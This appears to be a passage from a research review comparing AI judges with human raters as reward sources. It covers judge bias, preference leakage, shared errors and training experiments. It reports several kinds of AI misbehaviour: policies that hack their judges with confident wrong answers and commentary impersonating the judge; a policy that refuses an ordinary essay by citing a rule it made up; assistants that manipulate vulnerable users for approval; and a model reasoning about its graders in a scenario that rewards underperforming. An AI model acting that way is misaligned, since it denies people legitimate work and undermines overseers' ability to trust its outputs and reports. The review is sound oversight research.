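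The control is also stricter than a developer needs. It subtracts any favour the judge shows to other models' bad answers, including favour for familiar wording or for a false belief the judge shares with those models. But a policy in training earns reward from that favour too. Roytburg and colleagues show that little of the error depends on whether the judge wrote the answer, but the judge still rewards the wrong answer.

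The direction of the bias also varies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions. Two outside judges scored the answers, and the team treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The team counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

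Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Seven of the models were poor at telling much better answers from much worse ones. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 percentage points and four favoured others by more than 8, and stronger models were not reliably fairer.

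These scores include more than self-preference. The baseline corrects for how often the order of the answers changes a model's verdict, but not for a preference for the judge's own style. Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so that preference averages out of the baseline. Yang and colleagues also rely on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers are equally good, so a model with different standards could appear to favour or disfavour itself even when it applies those standards evenly.

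Two studies of newer judges found little favouritism towards models from the same family. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, GPT-5.4 scored GPT-5.5 at 52.6%, compared with 51.2% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2% from the open model GLM-5. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Each judge gave its own model a slightly higher score for accuracy, but GPT-5.4 rated its own descriptions lower than Gemini did. Both studies used specialised tasks, where a judge's taste may matter less than in open-ended writing.

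### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own writing. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of the smaller models that had only been pretrained, to avoid any influence from earlier training on other models' answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against each other in pairs.

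The team's measure compares the win rates that the two teachers give the same student. Let W(A,B) be student A's win rate according to judge B, and let M(A) be the average of W(A,A) and W(A,B). The preference leakage score is

½ × [(W(A,A) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B,B) − M(B)) / M(B)]

If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, each student averages 50% and the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6%, which in a symmetrical contest would mean each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins.

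Li and colleagues used this pairing to compare three ways the judge can be related to the model that writes the training data. The two may be the same model, one may inherit from the other (for example, by learning from its outputs), or they may belong to the same family, as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do.

| Relation between data writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
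| Inheritance, using the same prompts again | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A model trained on the judge's answers then wrote the training data for a new student. The judge favoured this student almost as much as one trained directly on its own answers. A developer who checks only which model wrote the training data could therefore miss the student's connection to the judge.

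The effect was missing for one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The pair's scores were −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. This may mean that neither teacher favoured its own student, or that the two have similar preferences. The measure can't distinguish these cases because it compares the teachers only with each other. It would miss a preference that both teachers share but people don't.

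The judges did not seem to recognise their students. When asked to identify their students' answers, they scored around chance or below. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain clues to their origin. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style while keeping the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The recognition and rewriting results fit better with judges favouring text that is familiar to them than with judges favouring text they recognise as their students'.

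Changing the training method produced the result most relevant to the comparison with human raters. In the main experiment, the students imitated text written by a teacher model that later judged them. In RLAIF, the judge usually supplies only verdicts. Li and colleagues approximated this with direct preference optimisation, in which the teachers chose between answers the student had written, and the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Verdicts on a fixed set of comparisons therefore transmitted far less of the judge's preferences than text did. Reinforcement learning could transmit more, because the policy keeps receiving new verdicts as it changes.

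Preference leakage is evidence that judges favour student models related to them. The students didn't have to predict what their judges would approve, because they had already learned a style the judges liked through imitation.

### Mistakes that models have in common

How often two models are right or wrong together is a misleading measure of whether they make the same mistakes. Two models that are each 90% accurate, and whose errors are independent, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match 82% of the time by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA that corrects for this chance agreement. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final choices.

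CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that each model keeps its average probability for the correct option and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If two models give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 and each question has four options, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance.

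The team had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but shared mistakes could explain much of it. A judge with no preference for similar models will still mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. The experiment shows that similar models get undeserved credit, but it doesn't separate the effect of preference from the effect of shared mistakes.

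Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper found no public statement of any direct relationship between them, so a developer can't always tell from company names which models are related to a judge.

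Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Some of the wrong options might mislead people too, but the comparison doesn't include human raters.

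The earlier finding that nine judges provide about as much information as two comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For k judges with average correlation φ, the effective number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), which for these nine gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction between two texts that didn't contradict each other. A policy that learned this error pattern could predict it in every judge on the panel.

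A developer might hope to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a judge from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit can be small. If two models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a model and its judge each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. With a less related judge that lowers the correlation to 0.26, this falls to 8.2%. But if that judge is also slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the rate rises to 9.5%.

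The two correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A judge's accuracy mattered more than its family for catching mistakes. The models in this study judged fixed claims, and errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges another's writing.

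Agreement alone can't show why two models make the same mistakes. As *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out, two models may agree because they reasoned independently, both saw the test questions in training, or inherited the same tendencies. These studies measured shared error, but none tested whether a policy can predict its judge.

### Whether a related policy predicts its judge better

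The closest evidence on prediction comes from studies of whether language models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did. The team concluded that a model has some access to facts about itself that its training examples don't contain.

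The advantage depended on training. Before fine-tuning, most models' predictions matched their own behaviour no better than they matched other models' behaviour. Only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly.

Later studies question whether a model has any special access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that one model's statements about language matched another model's behaviour more closely when the two models behaved similarly. A model's statements matched its own behaviour no better than this similarity would predict. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether a text was generated at a high or low temperature. The models judged their own text no more accurately than other models did.

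This disagreement matters less for AI judges, because a policy doesn't need introspection to predict a related judge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes introspection in the Binder experiment as an advantage over an outside model with the same information. If similar models predict each other better, a policy that starts from the judge's weights has an advantage even without introspection, because few models are more similar to the judge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compatible explanation, that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, whether or not they are aware of how they work.

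Even that advantage may disappear with enough evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A policy receives many verdicts in a long training run, so an unrelated policy might learn its judge's habits as well as a related one. Sharing a model or training data with the judge would then matter most early in training, or on kinds of answers the judge has rarely scored.

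These experiments are only indirect evidence, because none of them had a policy predict a judge's verdicts on the policy's own work. Predicting how it would answer a question is a different task for a model from predicting how it would grade another answer. Training also changes the policy but not a frozen judge, so the policy's predictions of its own behaviour become a less accurate guide to the judge's.

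Training a model on text from a related model could keep the two alike. In *Subliminal Learning*, for example, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait, even after the team had filtered out any reference to it. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

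The owl preference spread by a different process from preference leakage. In preference leakage, the students of GPT-4o and Gemini came from unrelated base models and still acquired a style that their teachers rated highly. That style consisted largely of features that another model could remove by rewriting the text. The owl preference passed only between models with a common origin, through patterns with no visible connection to owls. Cloud and colleagues trained their students on text, however, so their result doesn't establish that a judge's scores alone can transmit a trait. It is evidence that related models can become more alike, which might help a policy predict its judge, but it doesn't measure prediction.

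Some systems use one model as both writer and judge. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this arrangement in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. A model edited an essay while the same model, with different instructions, scored each draft and suggested improvements. Over repeated rounds, the judge's scores rose while human ratings stayed flat or fell. The drafts came to exploit the judge's errors even though the model's weights never changed.

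The writer may have learned what the judge liked from the comments it received after each draft, rather than from being the same model. Those comments would have helped an unrelated writer too. Pan and colleagues found that how large the gap was depended on the model's size and on how much editing history the two roles shared, but neither comparison isolates the effect of sharing weights. If the shared history caused the gap, a developer could reduce it by giving the judge a fresh context for each draft, even with the same model in both roles.

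## What policies learn when trained against AI judges and against people

Bias tests can identify a judge's errors, but only a training run can show whether a policy learns to exploit them. To check, researchers must score the policy's answers against a standard that isn't part of the reward. Most use math problems, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one.

### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

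In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. It read each solution without seeing the right answer and voted eight times on whether the solution's answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. The team used the right answers only to measure accuracy.

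The judge was a weaker model, chosen because a company may well use its previous model to train its next one. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The reward kept rising throughout training, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. A policy trained on the right answers peaked at 77.3% accuracy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in the team's blog post about the study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the policy learned to fool the judge in every set-up where it faced the judge alone.

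The policy's solutions took on an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. It also inserted commentary that impersonated the judge, about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy learned what influenced the judge, but it could have done so by trial and error, without predicting verdicts.

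A smaller experiment produced a wider gap between reward and accuracy. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. It judged its own answers without a reference answer, then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's approval was not inflated.

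Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the policy answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. The gap between the judge's approval and the truth is

gap = (share of wrong answers × rate of accepting them) − (share of right answers × rate of rejecting them)

so it can't exceed the share of wrong answers. A policy that is wrong 80% of the time can open a gap of up to 80 points. When Zhou let the same model reason, it was right on 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap after training was about nine points. A judge's errors therefore matter most on tasks that the policy usually fails.

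*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 pairings of two small policies with eight judges. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers instead. The smaller one showed no clear gain even then, so its failure to improve under most judges is weak evidence against them, but its collapse under the worst judges is stronger evidence.

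Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang found more support for a simpler explanation, that hacking depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%. In two comparisons Wang specified in advance, the policy that was weaker relative to its judge fooled it sooner. But 12 combinations of judge and policy are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one had a judge smaller than the policy.

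### Adding an opponent

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether adding a critic could keep the judge accurate. The same policy wrote a solution as the generator and argued that the solution was wrong as the critic. The judge read both the solution and the critique before voting. If a share r of the votes favoured the solution, the generator received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r.

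With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, 2.1 points higher than with the judge alone. This closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training on the right answers. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Part of that stability could come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator. However, matches between earlier and later versions of the two players suggest both had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. If so, the policy had settled, and slower training had not just delayed hacking.

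The critic also learned to tailor its writing to persuade the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques, won on almost every problem and made accuracy collapse. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Even then, the critic used bold text and capitals, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe it insisting on a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". It learned the same habits whether the team prompted it to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution. When the team weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the generator reply in a further round recovered most of the lost accuracy.

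Debate makes the judge no harder to predict, but it gives another model a reason to exploit the judge's errors in the opposite direction. A trick that wins votes for a bad solution then has to work even after an equally able opponent attacks it. This protection depends on keeping the two sides balanced, which the word limit did.

Other changes made things worse. For example, the policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton now suspect that a policy trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source is. If they are right, this is also true of a frozen reward model fitted to people's votes.

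### Equal agreement, opposite results

Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this agreement predicts what happens in training. They used open-ended requests, which have no answer key, and treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge.

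The reference judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these fine-tuned judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. The team then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the fine-tuned judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the reference judge to score their answers to new requests.

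The agreement figures below run from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect agreement with the reference judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Who gave the trained policies high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | The training judge only |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | The training judge only |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples from the reference judge | 86.0 | The training judge only |
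| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Both judges |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Both judges |

Agreement didn't predict how well a judge worked in training. The judge with the highest agreement, which had rubrics written by the reference judge, failed, while the judge with the lowest appeared to succeed. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either.

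Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. When asked for an ordinary essay on good habits, the policy refused, citing a rule it had made up to forbid that request, and then added text praising the refusal as correct. The team found the same strategy throughout more than 100 examples. Even after they rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn against the strategy, the judge still gave high scores.

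The apparent success in the last two rows of the table was therefore a failure that the reference judge couldn't detect. Policies trained against the other judges had exploited errors specific to those judges, so the reference judge gave their outputs low scores. The reasoning judges had copied the reference judge more closely, evidently including its weaknesses, so the Llama policy learned to fool gpt-oss-120b without receiving any scores from it in training.

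The strategy also worked on an unrelated judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. Only OpenAI's o3 scored higher in the comparison. On the benchmark's harder practical requests, the policy scored 39.1%, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86.2%. The two Qwen policies did much worse under GPT-4.1, so the result depends on the policy as well as the judge.

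The study had no human raters, but the researchers recognised the trick as soon as they looked at these outputs. A crowdworker who asked for an essay and received an invented rule against essays would hardly rate it above a real one. So at least some of what fools AI judges would not fool human raters, and a person can easily catch it by reading a few dozen outputs.

### Which errors a policy picks up

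Most of a judge's mistakes never affect the policy's behaviour outside training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to find out which mistakes do. Their policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

In one set of runs, an arbitrary fixed rule accepted about 35% of wrong answers. These were always the same answers, but they had nothing in common. By the end of training, the rule accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance, because the policy had only memorised individual mistakes that the rule accepted.

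Mistakes about a whole category had the opposite effect. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. A judge built on Qwen3.5-9B, set to accept only its most confident verdicts, rejected eleven of these answers. On questions outside the training set, the trained model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly before training, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

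To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve training answers. Under a grader about as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when all twelve answers earned approval and 90% when none did. Llama also refused more former capitals than its judges would have, and at the strictest setting it refused most of those its own judge would have accepted.

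Even if a judge repeats an error consistently, a policy can't generalise from it to new questions unless some feature links it to other errors. A policy may also turn a judge's mild uncertainty into a firm rule. In this case, accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss, because the policy refused fewer questions of other kinds.

The policy learned the judge's error from only a dozen examples. It gave up right answers instead of passing off wrong ones, so this is not reward hacking in the usual sense. It is unknown whether human raters would teach it the same error. A group of raters who doubted different answers would be unlikely to reject eleven of the twelve. Five AI judges voting together rejected ten or eleven because they shared the same doubt, and their verdicts removed 85% and 95% of the category in two tests.

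A grader's errors about the form of an answer also carry over to new questions, because the policy can use the same form in any answer. When a grader rewarded length, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This may help explain why rewards on training problems and new problems stayed much closer together under an AI judge than under the answer key, a result that puzzled Kenton and colleagues. The policy can use an authoritative tone in every answer, while a solution it has learned may help with only a few other problems.

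A judge can make such errors very consistently. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case from training a small policy, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with reference answers. One of 16 runs suddenly began to score far better after about 400 steps. On a sample of 150 questions at the end, the judge passed 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The policy had learned to add headings, bullet points and invented background sections.

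Su ran the judge five times on the same answers, and it gave the same grade every time on 95% to 97% of them. But it was consistently wrong about layout. Rewriting other policies' answers in a structured layout, without changing their content, raised their scores by 7 to 13 points. Su later switched to a five-line prompt at temperature zero and saw no further hacking. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because 15 of the 16 runs with the old prompt had also been normal.

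### Predicting the exploit before training

If a policy exploits only some of a judge's errors, a developer would like to know which. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple prediction. They listed 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, such as near-empty ones, and measured two things for each kind before training: how often the policy produced it, and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two by the number of outputs per step gives

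exposure = outputs per step × rate of production × rate of acceptance

With 256 outputs per step, a trick that appears in 2% of outputs and succeeds 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the more common trick first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the rarer one.

The prediction was correct in all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge. Predicting the trick with the highest acceptance rate would have been correct in only six. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where honest work rarely earned a reward, so an accepted trick received more credit. In some runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one, so the measure doesn't predict the whole course of training.

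These policies had help finding the tricks, because Lyu and colleagues had planted examples of them in the data used to prepare the policies. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original policy fell into any of the 14 categories, and three control runs without planted examples produced no exploitation in 300 steps.

This is good evidence that AI judges are easier to audit. Testing 14 tricks on 471 problems takes only about 6,600 verdicts. Sampling the policy also partly addresses the objection that an auditor has to think of the right feature to test, because the samples show what the policy already tends to write. But the method still starts from a list, and nobody would have thought to include a made-up rule against essays.

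### Exploits that work on several judges

A second judge can easily expose a trick that fools only the training judge. Zhou tested for such tricks in the 4-billion-parameter policy by having other models assess its wrong answers before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
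| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, including those not used in training. How closely a judge was related to the policy's model explains only part of the pattern. Llama, from another company, was the most resistant, but Gemma, also from another company, accepted slightly more wrong answers than the policy's own model did. Training against the unanimous panel didn't solve the problem either. The policy's wrong solutions had become fluent and tidy, and such solutions look right to any judge that assesses plausibility.

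When the judge was asked to recompute the problem while looking at the policy's answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before using the policy's reduced that to 1.2%. Once its own answer is fixed, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare with the judge's, so it is of little use for essays or advice.

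*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a second model to write instructions for an unchanged answering model, with the judge's score as the reward. On MT-Bench, the smallest answering model's scores from the judge, Cohere's Command R+, rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10. GPT-3.5, which had no role in training, raised its scores by about as much, from 7.58 to 8.07.

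The gains were largest on mathematics and reasoning, where accuracy stayed at exactly 25%. The answers now had clear headings and separate paragraphs, and the team suspects that this layout alone earned the higher marks. People who knew what kinds of manipulation to expect flagged 5 of 25 of these answers as manipulated, compared with 4 of 25 ordinary ones. The sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, but they caught nearly all the cruder tricks, such as invented citations, in samples of the same size.

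A neat layout could easily please people too, unlike the made-up rules in the Meta experiment by Liu and colleagues. But this study didn't ask people to score the answers, so despite its title, it shows how to reverse-engineer an AI judge that imitates human preferences.

Developers can also build a judge's preferences into a product without training a policy on its verdicts. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that search systems increasingly use AI judgments to rank documents or select training data. If a similar judge then grades the system, a high score may show only that the system and its grader share preferences.

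### What policies learn from people

Models can learn to exploit people in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave each person three to ten minutes to check a model's work from before and after ordinary RLHF training. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, and the researchers knew the correct answers.

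Training made the model better at convincing people without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had asked it to mislead, the policy learned to select or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed simple tests. Similarly, Zhou later found that with AI judges, accuracy stayed flat while errors became more persuasive.

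People in that experiment evaluated the policy but didn't provide its training rewards. Those came from stand-ins for human judgment, including a fitted reward model and, for programs, a small set of simple tests. The result therefore shows that errors a policy learns from a stand-in also fool people, but it doesn't show how quickly a policy would learn from people's own judgments.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained policies on feedback from a product's users. The policies acted as assistants for tasks such as therapy-style conversation and travel booking, and learned to manipulate or deceive users for approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the policy learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

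Cotra expected this weakness in a varied pool of raters. But language models played the users in this experiment, so the result is evidence more about a mixed group of evaluators than about human psychology. Filtering out harmful conversations with an AI judge helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

The most direct comparison of human and AI feedback is still the one by Lee and colleagues at Google. They trained one policy on people's choices and another on an AI judge's choices, each through a reward model, and then asked people to compare the results.

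| Comparison, as rated by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

In a third task, people rated 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback and 76% after training on human feedback. This is strong evidence that AI feedback can produce models people like just as well. If AI judges' errors had been far easier to exploit in this kind of training, people should have noticed a difference in the output, unless they made the same errors.

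This finding needs careful interpretation because people's preferences were the only standard. A policy that had learned to please people with confident mistakes would have scored well. The comparison also tested each policy after a moderate amount of training through a reward model, so it can't show what much longer training would have done. In AlpacaFarm, the other experiment with both kinds of feedback, policies trained on human votes did somewhat better, again with people as the graders.

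### How far the studies can be compared

More experiments have found policies that fool AI judges than policies that fool people, but the experiments' designs don't support the conclusion that AI judges are easier to fool.

| Study | Source of reward | Independent standard | Tests both human and AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | AI judge scoring every output | Known answers | No |
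| Wang | AI judge scoring every output | Known answers | No |
| Liu and colleagues | AI judge scoring every output | A larger AI judge and the researchers' own reading | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Stand-ins for human judgment | Known answers and full tests | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Mainly reward models fitted to human or AI choices | None beyond people's preferences | Yes |
| AlpacaFarm | Reward models fitted to human or AI votes | None beyond graders' preferences | Yes |

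Some of these studies have known answers and others test feedback from both AI judges and people, but no study does both. They therefore can't show whether a policy exploits an AI judge's systematic errors more than a crowd's.

Another difference is that in most of the AI-judge experiments, the judge evaluates everything the policy writes, as the reward model does in RLHF but human raters do not. Several of these experiments also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, though Liu and colleagues found that adding it did not prevent hacking.

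Training length accounts for some of the hacking but not all of it. The Llama policy in the Meta experiment needed roughly 700 to 1,000 steps before its scores from the reference judge began to climb quickly, which is far more feedback than a team of raters could supply directly. Hacking took much less feedback in Wang's experiment. Each step used 64 outputs, and the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way to 100% after 13 to 50 steps, or about 800 to 3,200 verdicts. People could in principle supply that much feedback, since OpenAI's early raters made 5,000 choices for a single style of prose.

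However, those judges were small and made mistakes in school arithmetic that an attentive person would catch. One accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. On such problems, people would make fewer errors for the policy to learn. But a strong AI judge might make fewer errors than a person who has ten minutes to check a long program, and Wen and colleagues showed how much people miss.

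The kinds of output that policies learned are easier to compare than the rates. Fluent, confident and well-presented mistakes fooled AI judges in several experiments and people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Fake commentary in the judge's voice, invented rules and near-empty answers have appeared only in training against AI judges. A developer who trains on AI verdicts therefore faces both kinds of exploit. Anyone who reads the outputs will easily spot the second kind, but well-presented mistakes can get past a human check too.

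## What frontier training runs and released products show

Most of the policies in the training experiments could have learned to exploit their judges by trial and error, without forming any beliefs about the judge. Frontier models are better equipped to form such beliefs because they write out long reasoning before they answer, and their training text includes a great deal about how companies train models like them. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to check whether models in real training runs form beliefs about their evaluator and act on those beliefs.

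### Reasoning about the grader in an OpenAI run

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, a reasoning model it had released the year before. This part aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers tested snapshots of the model during training and searched its written reasoning for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model faces. The term is broader than the training game that Cotra described, because it also covers models in tests and in released products. A model that metagames can still be wrong about how it will be scored.

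The narrowest count covered only samples in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested. These rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests over the run, even though the training included no such tests. They stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't simply begun to suspect an alignment test everywhere. Broader metagaming, which another model counted by reading the reasoning, rose on both kinds of test.

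Some of the model's guesses about scoring were specific. In a scenario that pressured it to falsify logs, the model considered that the scoring perhaps "uses LLM to evaluate believability" or looks for certain keywords. In an impossible programming task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its way around the requirements. A model in a production run can therefore consider, without prompting, that its evaluator may be an AI judge and consider what such a judge would look for.

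In the log scenario, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase wasn't only due to longer reasoning. Incentives seem to matter more than length. In another scenario, the model learns that a score above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training in this version, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score blocked deployment.

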